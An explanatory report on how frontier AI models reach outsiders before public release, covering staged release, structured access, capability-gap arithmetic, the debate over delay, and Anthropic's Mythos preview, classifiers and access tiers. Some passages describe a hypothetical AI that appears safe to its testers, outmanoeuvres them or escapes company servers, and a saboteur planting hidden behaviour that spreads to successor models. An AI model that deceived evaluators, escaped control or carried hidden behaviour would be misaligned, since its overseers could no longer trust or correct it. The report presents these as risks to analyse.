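# How frontier AI capabilities reach outsiders before public release

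## The stages from finished training to public release

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability at the time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models, and the public is rarely the first to use them. After training ends, the company's own staff work with the model, outside evaluators test it, and selected customers sometimes get early access. Public release, or general availability, is the point at which any eligible customer can use the model without individual approval. Some models stay inside the company for months before release, and some are never released.

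A model usually moves from internal use to outside testing, then to a restricted preview, and then to general availability. For some models, the developer also publishes the weights. Developers sometimes skip stages or run two at once. At each stage, the important questions are who can use the model, what they can do with it, and whether the developer can withdraw it.

### From trained weights to a public product

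Training a language model means adjusting its weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model predicts text well. The result is a file of those weights, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without the developer. Developers save versions of the model, called checkpoints, during training. It is not always clear when a model is finished, because a developer may give testers one checkpoint, train it further, and sell customers a later one. A test score therefore applies to the checkpoint the testers had, which may differ from the one sold.

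A developer can give outsiders a copy of such a file, or keep the file on its own servers and let them use the model remotely. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, points out that a model is both information, which people can copy and inspect, and a tool, which they can use without having the file. He compares remote use to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The developer can cancel remote access, but it cannot recall a file it has shared, and the recipient can pass the file on.

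The developer's staff and its own software systems are the first users, and this internal deployment needs no announcement. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks access on six levels, the most closed of which covers systems known only to a select group inside the company. Staff who have the weights can retrain the model, connect it to other programs, or run it without the filters that will later apply to customers. The company can switch the model off at any time because it controls every machine that holds a copy. Usage varies, but the forum post *Staged release* distinguishes "deployment", which includes use that never leaves the laboratory, from "release", which requires outside users.

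Outside testers come next, usually in small numbers and under contract. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises the terms of an early contract of this kind, which OpenAI wrote for researchers studying its text generator GPT-2. A partner could use the model only for approved research and could not share it with third parties. It had to update OpenAI every four weeks and submit any manuscript for safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. The agreement ended with the evaluation period, and either side could end it earlier on 30 days' notice. Some of this protection was only legal. OpenAI gave partners the model itself, a secure interface for generating text from it, or both, and it had to rely on partners who held a copy to obey any requirement to delete it. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that each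 additional partner raised the chance of a premature release through a hack or a leak.

In a restricted preview, customers chosen by the developer or approved by a government use the model for their own work through the developer's servers. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a current example. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) notes that if a problem appears, a developer hosting the model for a small group can update or shut down every instance with little disruption. A vetted-access programme is more permanent. Organisations apply, pass a check, and receive a model or a capability that ordinary users do not get. Places can be scarce. When OpenAI (2020) opened an academic programme for its GPT-3 models, it had tens of thousands of applicants and began with what it called a very limited number of researchers.

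At general availability, users no longer need individual approval. Most people use the model in an application where they type and read. Businesses more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the developer's servers. An API may also permit fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's own data. The developer can still cut off any user. OpenAI (2024) told the US government that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and that it could not have done so if the hackers had been running the weights on their own hardware. OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it sells API access, but the mechanism is hard to dispute. However, a user who is cut off keeps every output already collected and can train another model on those outputs to give it some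 of the original's abilities, a technique called distillation.

Some developers also publish the model's weights. Anyone can then download this open-weight model, run it privately, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The practical limit is hardware, since large models need more computing power than a personal machine has. The developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model, and Gipiškis and colleagues observe that a leak has the same effect. A developer can ask people to sign terms of use before they download the model, but it checks them only once and can do little to stop them from sharing the file. If a developer publishes the weights on the first day, it loses control of the model at the same time as the model becomes generally available.

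### Knowing of a model, reading its scores, using it

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, including a version with 1.5 billion parameters. (Parameters are the model's weights, and their number is the common measure of its size.) OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that this version scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a language-understanding test on which the previous record was 63.7%. The public could use only a version less than a tenth of the size.

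The public learns different things from an announcement, published test scores and access to the model. An announcement shows that a model exists and perhaps what its best outputs look like. Scores provide more information, but readers have to trust whoever ran the tests. People who can use the model can check the scores and ask questions the developer never planned to answer. In an example Solaiman gives, outsiders worked out the sizes of the GPT-3 models by running a standard set of tests through the API.

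Outsiders sometimes have partial access to a model before its release. In May 2019, OpenAI published a large dataset of text generated by all four sizes of GPT-2 so that researchers could study the output of a model they could not prompt. The public can also use a model without knowing what it is, when a developer tests it under another name.

People can have access to a model without having access to everything it can do. Shevlane cites Google's Vision API, which recognises only the faces of a particular set of celebrities, and only for customers Google has approved. His other example is a developer that does not want its language model to give medical diagnoses. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, which would take the ability away from everyone, or it could vet customers and turn away those who want diagnoses, which would leave the ability in the model for anyone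 with access.

*Staged release* lists further ways to hold something back at launch, such as disabling fine-tuning or plugins. A commenter adds that a laboratory may have private scaffolding (software around a model that helps it carry out longer tasks) that suits its model better than anything outsiders have. If so, staff get more out of the same weights than customers do. A benchmark score from a run without safeguards can overstate what ordinary users get in the fields that the safeguards cover.

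### Lag and capability gap

Lag is the time between one group getting a capability and another group getting it. The capability gap is the difference in measured capability between the best models available to each group on a given date. Any use of these terms should specify the two groups, because the lag between a company's staff and its paying customers can differ greatly from the lag between closed and open-weight models.

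Measuring a gap takes a common scale. One such scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model that the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Suppose the best score available to insiders at time *t* is *F(t)*, and the public reaches every level a time *L* later. The public's best score is then *F(t − L)*, and the gap is *F(t) − F(t − L)*. If scores rise at a steady rate, this comes to:

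gap ≈ rate of progress × lag

When progress runs at 15 ECI points a year, a four-month lag leaves the public about 5 points behind. If progress doubles to 30 points a year, the same lag leaves the public 10 points behind. A company that still spends four months on testing and previews will then have doubled the gap without changing any policy. To hold the gap at 5 points, it would have to cut the lag to two months.

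The formula gives an average, and the gap on a particular day can be quite different because models improve in jumps. Suppose insiders get a new model every six months, each 7.5 points better than the last, and the public gets each one four months later. The rate is still 15 points a year, but the gap is 7.5 points for four months and zero for the next two, for an average of 5. A measurement taken just after a public release will therefore show a much smaller gap than one taken the week before. A single index also averages over subjects, so when the overall gap is 5 points, the gap in a subject such as computer security can be much larger.

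### GPT-2 and the move to an interface

Arguments about withholding a language model on safety grounds go back to GPT-2. In February 2019, OpenAI said it was holding back the larger versions because it feared people would use them to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. At first this looked like a partial release with no definite plan to publish the rest. In May, OpenAI called the plan "staged release", and it published all four sizes over nine months.

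| Month in 2019 | Size (parameters) | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text |
| August | 774 million | Report on social impacts, model contract for research partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, a detector for GPT-2 text |

(OpenAI's first posts gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

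OpenAI hoped to learn from how people used each version before releasing a larger one. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's dissertation on how AI laboratories control what they share, describes this as a feedback loop. OpenAI monitored online forums for misuse and shared the unreleased versions with four research partners. It also wanted to give other people time to build detectors and to become more sceptical of what they read.

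The findings were mixed. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91, and OpenAI cited the small gain from the second-largest model to the largest as a reason to release. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, whereas OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need about 99.9% or better. The forum monitoring found talk of misuse but no code or campaigns. This is decent evidence about amateurs but, as Solaiman and colleagues conceded, poor evidence about states and organised criminals, because those groups do not plan on public forums.

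Researchers disagreed sharply over whether OpenAI should have held anything back. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some called the decision a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. Hugh Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, argued that secrecy suits destructive technologies but not deceptive ones, which lose their force once everyone knows about them, as happened with Photoshop. He also complained that OpenAI had hand-picked its samples, and judged the unselected ones weaker. He later published a correction because he had linked to the wrong page of samples, and the unselected ones were much closer in quality to the hand-picked ones than he had thought. The Gradient's reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, argued that fake media had never been so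 easy to make and that weighing misuse before release was the only sustainable way to do research. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model but criticised how it had done so, particularly its hints of danger without supporting evidence.

Whether or not the model was dangerous, the plan worked only if other laboratories also held back, and Shevlane notes that many of them could afford to train such a model. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich decided not to publish his version, but two researchers at Brown University published a similar model in August, partly to show that it could be done. If theirs was as good as the original, the public was closer to six months behind OpenAI than nine. Willison (2024) writes in *GPT-2 five years later* that by June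 2024 anyone could train a model of that class from scratch for about $20.

In June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API, at first in a private beta for approved users, and kept the weights. It gave three reasons: selling access would pay for research, smaller firms could not afford to run models of that size themselves, and OpenAI could respond to misuse after launch, which it could not do once it had published a model's weights. Developers had to pass a review before launching an application.

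The meaning of "staged release" changed as release methods changed. For GPT-2, it meant releasing the weights of weaker models first and stronger ones later. For models behind an API, according to *Staged release*, the term has no precise definition and covers almost any release that starts with limits on the number of users, the strength of the model or the available features. Among the models from 2018 to 2022 that Solaiman surveyed, closed or limited access became more common after GPT-2, and the more powerful models, especially those from large companies, tended to be closed.

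## Arguments for and against holding a model back

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because people might misuse it and because others needed time to prepare. Later arguments for holding models back mostly extend one of these concerns, either to keeping control of a capability once people are using it or to giving defenders and institutions a head start. Few call for keeping a model from the public forever, so much of the disagreement is about what happens during the delay.

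### Keeping control

Shevlane gives the fullest version of the control argument, which he calls structured access. He argues that withholding practical know-how does not neatly separate safe uses from dangerous ones, because users either know too little to use a technology at all or know enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but anyone who found substitute code online could run the full model and get the same offensive output.

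When a developer offers a model only through remote access, users never hold the weights, so the developer can set controls on who uses the model, for what purpose and how often. Safeguards on published weights, by contrast, are cheap to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. Remote access also lets a developer change its rules later, which matters because developers are bad at predicting what people will do with a new model.

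Structured access covers only part of the range that Solaiman describes, which has six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable weights and fully open. Towards the open end, outsiders can audit and study the model more easily, but the developer has less control over risks. She sees risks at the closed end too, because a developer's own staff miss things. When Meta released its Galactica language model with a public demo, outsiders pointed out risks such as disinformation so quickly that Meta took the demo down within three days.

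The control argument rests on the assumption that access does not leak. Solaiman doubts this because a developer cannot fully monitor whether approved users share screens, passwords or the weights themselves. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its first hosted release. She still thinks gating has some value because it makes sharing harder.

It also assumes that a user who is turned away cannot get the same capability elsewhere, which becomes less true over time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3. One company's access rules can therefore restrict a capability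 for only a limited time.

### Buying time to adapt

If control is temporary, a delay has to be useful for something else. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from those aimed at a fixed capability. Only a few companies can train the most capable model at any given time, and governments can keep track of them. But a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, gets cheaper to reproduce every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land came under scrutiny. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that nuclear nonproliferation was enormously costly, and was enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

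Toner proposes treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society knows what is coming and can prepare. For example, governments could stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic or help infrastructure operators improve their security. In her view, slowing the spread of a capability or predicting it earlier would lengthen the buffer.

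Bernardi and colleagues sort preparations by when they interrupt a harm. If criminals might use AI to write convincing phishing emails, a company can hide its staff's contact details (avoidance), train staff to recognise the emails (defence), or keep false documents on its servers so that thieves cannot trust what they steal (remedy). Some of these measures do not require access to the new model.

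Delaying a model's release achieves little if nobody uses the time to prepare. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, compare restricted access to a quarantine. China kept Covid-19 out for two years, but its vaccines were weaker than the mRNA ones and few elderly people took them, so a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended. In their view, a preview of a hacking-capable model needs to come with work on choosing which defenders to help first, turning the model into tools those defenders can use, and delivering them.

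In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the vendor and waits, typically 90 days, before publishing it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI models with a mathematical game. A laboratory chooses how many weeks defenders will have a new model before everyone else. An attacker and a defender then race to exploit or patch the same software flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit (code that takes advantage of it). The defender has to find the flaw and write, test and ship a patch, which users then take about nine weeks to install.

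Each week, each side attempts one step and succeeds with a probability *κ* that depends on its model. A step takes 1/*κ* weeks on average, so the average time to get through all the steps is:

expected weeks = Σ 1/*κᵢ*

For Claude Mythos Preview, the paper estimates weekly probabilities of 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for writing an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. Shipping the patch takes one week. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, which takes 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7 weeks on average. The defender has to find the flaw and then write, test and ship a patch, which takes about 10. The table applies the same calculation to three release policies, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the older model.

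| Release policy | Defender ships a patch | Attacker has an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the new model at once | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Nobody gets it | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Defender gets it first | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

The defender finishes first only with a head start. In the full game, the attacker can also work backwards from a published patch to the flaw it fixes. With two flaws, the best head start is 24 weeks, which reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27. When Landolt and colleagues varied their estimates at random, giving the defender some head start was the best policy in 80% to 95% of draws, depending on which pair of models they compared.

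The mechanism is more convincing than the numbers. The probabilities come from five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1, that converted benchmark results into weekly success rates. The best head start falls from 24 weeks to 12 when there is one flaw instead of two. The result also depends on how much the laboratory loses from each week of delay, which nobody has measured. Landolt and colleagues chose a value for this loss at which an intermediate delay came out best in a trial run, though some head start remained the best policy at the other values they examined. The attacker keeps the older model for the whole period, so the game leaves out leaks, thefts and rival releases. The game's single defender represents everyone who needs protection, but a real preview reaches only some of them.

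### The case against delay

The blog post *Beware delaying public deployment* was written when Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for four months without releasing it publicly. It focuses mainly on the risk that an AI system could take over, either in pursuit of goals no human has or on behalf of a small group of people. In its simplified account, a company uses an AI internally for AI research, and that AI builds a more capable successor. The company releases the successor, which takes over if it is able and inclined to.

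The post uses *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario, to illustrate why safety checks at release may come too late. In the scenario, an AI fully automates AI research in late 2027. By December, its successor is superintelligent, has goals its makers did not intend, and has the trust of company and government leaders, while the public is using models that are months behind. The catastrophe comes after release, but the successor got its goals earlier, during internal use, from the AI that built it. By the time anyone tests the successor, it may be able to appear safe, outmanoeuvre the people trying to block its release, or escape from the company's servers. Competition between companies and countries will also push towards release.

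The post adds that delay has its own drawbacks, because a wide gap between internal and public models makes it harder for society to understand and respond to the technology, concentrates power in the company, and keeps useful tools from outside safety researchers. It concludes that companies should not delay release unless they also slow development and internal use. It also raises concerns about laws that apply mainly at release, such as California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish a risk assessment before deploying a frontier model publicly.

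The claim that checks at release come too late is persuasive for an AI that does nearly all of a company's research. It is weaker for a model that only assists human researchers, because its successor is less likely to be able to defeat the tests. For a model like that, the case against delay depends mostly on the drawbacks of waiting.

The post also concedes that delay helps prevent misuse in the near term, though it describes the effect as unclear over roughly one to five years and probably bad after that. A permanent lead for defenders might be the best protection against misuse, but it would be expensive and require discipline, and a sudden jump in public capabilities could then catch society unprepared. The post says that speeding up AI research is plausibly the biggest downside of public release, since rivals can use the model in their own research or distil it, but its guess is that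 the benefits are larger.

Toner limits her argument to misuse and is much less confident that adaptation would help against an AI takeover. Someone could consistently accept both positions and favour a few months' delay for a model that is good at hacking but not for one that is about to automate AI research.

*The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) describes the risks to a model while it is still internal. A foreign government that wants to reach the frontier has to steal the newest model before release, since stealing a public one would leave it months behind. A saboteur could plant hidden behaviour in an internal model, which might pass it on to the models it helps to train. Companies have reasons to underspend on security, because strict measures slow research and some of the benefits go to competitors. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for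 AI companies, with the fifth meant to withstand the most capable states. In its model card for Gemini 2.5, Google claimed alignment with the second.

Releasing a model sooner would not remove these risks, because a model that customers use through an API is still a file on the company's servers that a thief can take. A delay does lengthen the period in which the stolen model is better than anything the thief could buy. Delaney and Acharya object to keeping a model internal with nobody outside watching, but they do not call for faster release. They want the government to know more about internal models and to help companies secure them, and they support giving defenders early access in the meantime.

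### Who gets the head start

A restricted preview gives some firms a tool that their competitors cannot buy. A chosen software company can fix its products months before a rival can, and it gets an earlier start in learning to work with the model. Ee and Kraprayoon, who favour managed access, accept that it divides organisations into haves and have-nots, delays benefits and makes developers' claims harder to verify. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank where Kraprayoon and Delaney work, notes that the launch partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's preview programme for Mythos, include 12 major technology firms. Federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure appear to be less involved. IAPS adds that developers choose participants without seeing governments' classified intelligence about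 threats.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that if only a few organisations can run a model, people outside the programme cannot easily measure how many of its reported flaws are real or how good its patches are. They also cannot tell whether the model reduced the total security work or passed it on to the people who maintain the software.

The usual reply is that the chosen firms protect many others. If a cloud provider fixes a flaw in its systems, all its customers benefit. This helps users of widely shared software but does much less for a hospital or port authority with old equipment and few security staff. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest sending engineers to work inside such organisations, at public expense.

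Shevlane has a more general reply to the charge that controlled access concentrates power, arguing that giving everyone a technology gives nobody a say in how others use it. Wide availability also doesn't always help the weak. Anyone can own handcuffs, but the power to make arrests stays with the police, and an employee cannot put the boss under AI surveillance. This is a reasonable answer to people who want every model published, but not to a firm that was left out of a preview and wants the same terms as its competitor. For that case, Shevlane separately suggests letting governments or independent bodies set the rules for access.

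### Proposals that try to meet both sides

One option is to disclose a capability early without giving early access to the model. Society could then start preparing without giving attackers anything new to use or any firm special treatment. In the system card for its Deep Research product, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner takes this to mean that the buffer for that capability had already begun. Bernardi and colleagues propose starting even earlier, with reports on large training runs and then test results before deployment. As a precedent, they cite two US government research agencies that funded work on protecting infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws became widespread.

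However, rivals learn from disclosure what is possible, and disclosure may be a poor substitute for use. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, full public use helps people understand what an AI can do and makes society aware of it. The post estimates that giving access only to a limited group of outside partners misses most of the benefits of public release. Disclosure alone would presumably miss even more of those benefits.

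Another option is to restrict access in tiers with published conditions. OpenAI runs its own version, Trusted Access for Cyber, which verifies the identity of people doing high-risk security work, offers companies a separate route to access, and invites some researchers to use more permissive tools. Toh and Jain would have regulators or independent bodies run the tiers. Their lowest tier, for learning, is broadly open and deliberately limited in capability. The middle tier, for research and development, requires more identification and monitoring as capability rises. The top tier is for vetted organisations using frontier systems, with every use recorded.

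They score a system on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its purpose and safety record. The highest tier that any of these indicates applies:

*T* = max(*T*capability, *T*autonomy, *T*domain, *T*usage/safety)

A moderately capable model that can act for long periods without supervision would therefore move up a tier. Moving the decision to an outside body reduces the developer's conflict of interest, but it does not give many more people access to the most capable models. Toh and Jain acknowledge this, and also that weights leak and some developers will publish anyway. They define the top tier as "at or near the frontier", but many of the dangers come from fixed capabilities. When cheaper models catch up with today's frontier, regulators will have to either relax the rules for those capabilities or restrict more and more models. Toner uses uranium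 to describe this problem. Tiers for customers also do not restrict the developer's internal use.

*Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that companies publicly release models that can nearly or fully automate AI research before using them for their own research. This would close the gap between the company and the public, but defenders would lose their head start and rivals would gain a research tool. Developers could try to block customers from using the model for frontier AI research, which the post says Anthropic has begun trying to do.

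### Where the predictions differ

Some of these disagreements are about facts that outsiders could check. A head start works only if defenders fix flaws as well as find them. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* (from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank) predicts that attackers will move faster than patches if defenders keep working at human speed. In Landolt and colleagues' game, the results depend most on how quickly defenders write and test patches. The relevant figure is the share of flaws found during a preview that users have patched by public release. If defenders found many flaws but users installed few fixes, that would count against the policy.

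The benefit of holding a model back also depends on how soon others match it. On the estimates above, a defender needs about 10 weeks to ship a patch and users need another nine to install it, a total of more than four months. If a rival releases an equal model before then, or somebody publishes the weights of one, attackers get the capability before the protection is complete. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate from past trends that open-weight models lag by about eight months, which would leave enough time. But that is a general figure that doesn't cover competing closed models, and the lag in hacking ability could be shorter.

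Critics of delay expect that restricting release won't slow internal use, so the gap between internal and public capabilities will keep growing. But *Beware delaying public deployment* mentions that US export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable may have delayed its internal use too. If restrictions on release regularly delay internal use, much of the objection no longer applies.

The two sides also differ on whether people prepare for a capability they have only read about. The argument for early disclosure depends on governments and companies spending money and changing their practices before release. If they do so only after the public has used the model, the critics are right that society learns about a capability through use. Attack rates after release would be the most direct evidence on misuse, but they are hard to interpret because nobody can observe what would have happened without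 the delay.

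## What company records show about restricted previews

Anthropic's restricted preview of its Mythos models is well documented and gives some evidence on whether defenders use a head start to fix flaws or only to find them. Most of the numbers come from Anthropic, which chose the participants, compiled the results and sells the models.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing to find and fix vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use to break into or disrupt a system. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic said it had no plans to make the model generally available, according to the announcement quoted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds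 necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). The company hoped to release other "Mythos-class" models, its name for models this capable, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software. Willison, a software developer who was not a partner, said that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but he thought the caution was justified. He also checked an Anthropic researcher's account of a 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system, and traced a fix dated 25 March to code of about that age. The fix came 13 days before Anthropic announced the preview, so Anthropic was already reporting flaws before the announcement.

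Some partners could access the model through a cloud provider. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) describes a preview that opened the same day in one region, Northern Virginia. Only organisations on an allow-list could use it, and AWS account teams contacted them.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced an expansion to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements before getting access. Many were in industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic looked for organisations where an attacker compromising their code would be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic has not published a full list, but *Anthropic expands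 Claude Mythos access worldwide, adds India and 14 other countries* (Arora, 2026) mentions unconfirmed reports that NATO, Samsung and the EU's cybersecurity agency were included.

Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. The enlarged programme had about 200 members, or at most one for every thousand in that estimate.

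Anthropic said in its 2 June post that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June, it publicly released Claude Fable 5 and described the model's safeguards as robust enough. The testing behind that claim included more than 1,000 hours of work by outsiders paid to find ways around the safeguards, so Anthropic was probably well into testing when it published the earlier post. Anyone planning around the 2 June statement would have expected a longer wait. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic went from calling existing safeguards insufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months.

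Fable 5 was released 63 days after the first announcement, but it was not the model that partners had been using. Anthropic's system card describes a new language model in two configurations, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases. The public therefore waited 63 days for an equivalent model, and Fable 5 is equivalent only on subjects where it answers freely.

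After the launch, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscription plans only until 22 June. It planned to charge extra from then on because it could not predict demand. A US export-control order that month led it to suspend both versions temporarily. Anthropic released 5.1 on 1 September and 5.2 on 9 November, each with a public Fable version and a restricted Mythos version.

### One model in two versions

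Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but differ in the software that screens requests. Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable for signs of hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation. If they flag a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable, and Anthropic tells the user about the switch.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent evaluators found some of their test prompts to Fable were refused or passed to Opus 4.8. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log event, so a tester who overlooked that event could mistake an answer from Opus for one from Fable.

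Anthropic made the classifiers broad on purpose. The hacking classifier covers exploits and other steps in an attack, such as reconnaissance and moving from one machine to another. In biology and chemistry, Fable 5 hands over most requests, including harmless ones. Anthropic said that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but that average covers all users, and a biologist might run into them every day. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* said that examples of the filters in action were already spreading online and that the filters looked quite sensitive.

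Anthropic lifts Mythos's safeguards in a particular field for a particular customer. Glasswing partners got the model without the cybersecurity blocks. Anthropic planned to give selected biology researchers a version that kept those blocks but removed the biology and chemistry ones. It can make such changes without retraining the model, and it can reverse them.

The public version still has the dangerous abilities, so anyone who defeats the classifiers can use them. At launch, Anthropic said outside testers had found no universal jailbreak (a method that gets past the safeguards on almost any request), although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one.

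Anthropic also intended at first to weaken Fable 5's help with AI development without telling the user. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the planned methods, which included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic estimated that these would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Within 48 hours, it dropped the secrecy and switched to visibly handing such requests to Opus 4.8. Under the original plan, an outside researcher testing Fable 5 on AI development would have measured a weaker model than the one Anthropic had, with no way of knowing it.

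For version 5.2, Anthropic limited some of these abilities during training instead. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that the company held back gains in skills such as optimising code for AI chips and improving the design of language models. Because the limit is in the weights, vetted customers cannot get those gains either.

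The classifiers have become less intrusive. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5.1 wrongly blocked fewer requests than Fable 5 did at launch, but it was still more likely to block requests than Claude Opus 5, a less restricted public model. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, including drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If those two fields accounted for all the blocks, these figures imply that about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were in cybersecurity.

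These relative figures do not show what share of requests Fable 5.2 still blocks, or how many of the newly allowed requests are harmless. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean most of the change came from removing false alarms. To check this, an outsider would need to run a set of requests already sorted into harmless and harmful through both versions.

### Vetting, retention and price

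Anthropic picked the first Glasswing partners itself. Security teams could also apply to the separate Cyber Verification Program, which offered Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models with fewer safeguards. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Anthropic merged the two programmes on 6 October into one with three tiers. All three include Mythos 5.1. The table combines details from CNA, Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. Penetration testing means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weak points.

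| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Checks | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Identity check | A few days |
| Red Team | Also penetration testing and simulated attacks | Organisations only | Company check, phishing-resistant login, controlled credentials | A few weeks |
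| Specialized | Also tests on systems such as power grids and flight software | A small group authorised to test such systems | Joint review with the US government | Unknown |

Existing Glasswing members move into the Specialized tier and need no new approval for the models they already use. Members of the Red Team tier can test only systems they have permission to test, and some actions, such as deploying ransomware, remain blocked.

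Anthropic tested the access tiers with Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated multi-stage attacks. In each tier, the model made five attempts at each of 10 challenges. For a user with no special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the model completed the other four. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that this is effectively the same as the model's 67.6% success rate with no safeguards.

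A Red Team member therefore has the whole capability for attacks of this kind, and protection depends on the vetting, rules and monitoring. The Defense tier's result is harder to interpret. Its safeguards are meant to block attacks, but four got through, and the test does not measure how often the safeguards interrupt legitimate defensive work.

From 9 June, Anthropic required all customers of Mythos-class models, including those using them through other companies' clouds, to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. It keeps this data to catch attacks spread over many requests, each of which looks innocent. It said it would not train models on the data and would log every time an employee looked at it. Some evaluators responded by withholding their private test questions from Fable 5, which made independent checking harder.

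Companies that had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data later got an exception. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* allows eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program to keep that arrangement until a new system is ready. The new system will keep the records in the customer's own cloud storage and run automated monitoring on them there.

Price is no longer much of a barrier. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) and $50 per million output tokens, less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Version 5.2 costs $8 for input and $40 for output. The restricted and public versions have the same standard price, so a vetted customer pays nothing extra to have the blocks removed.

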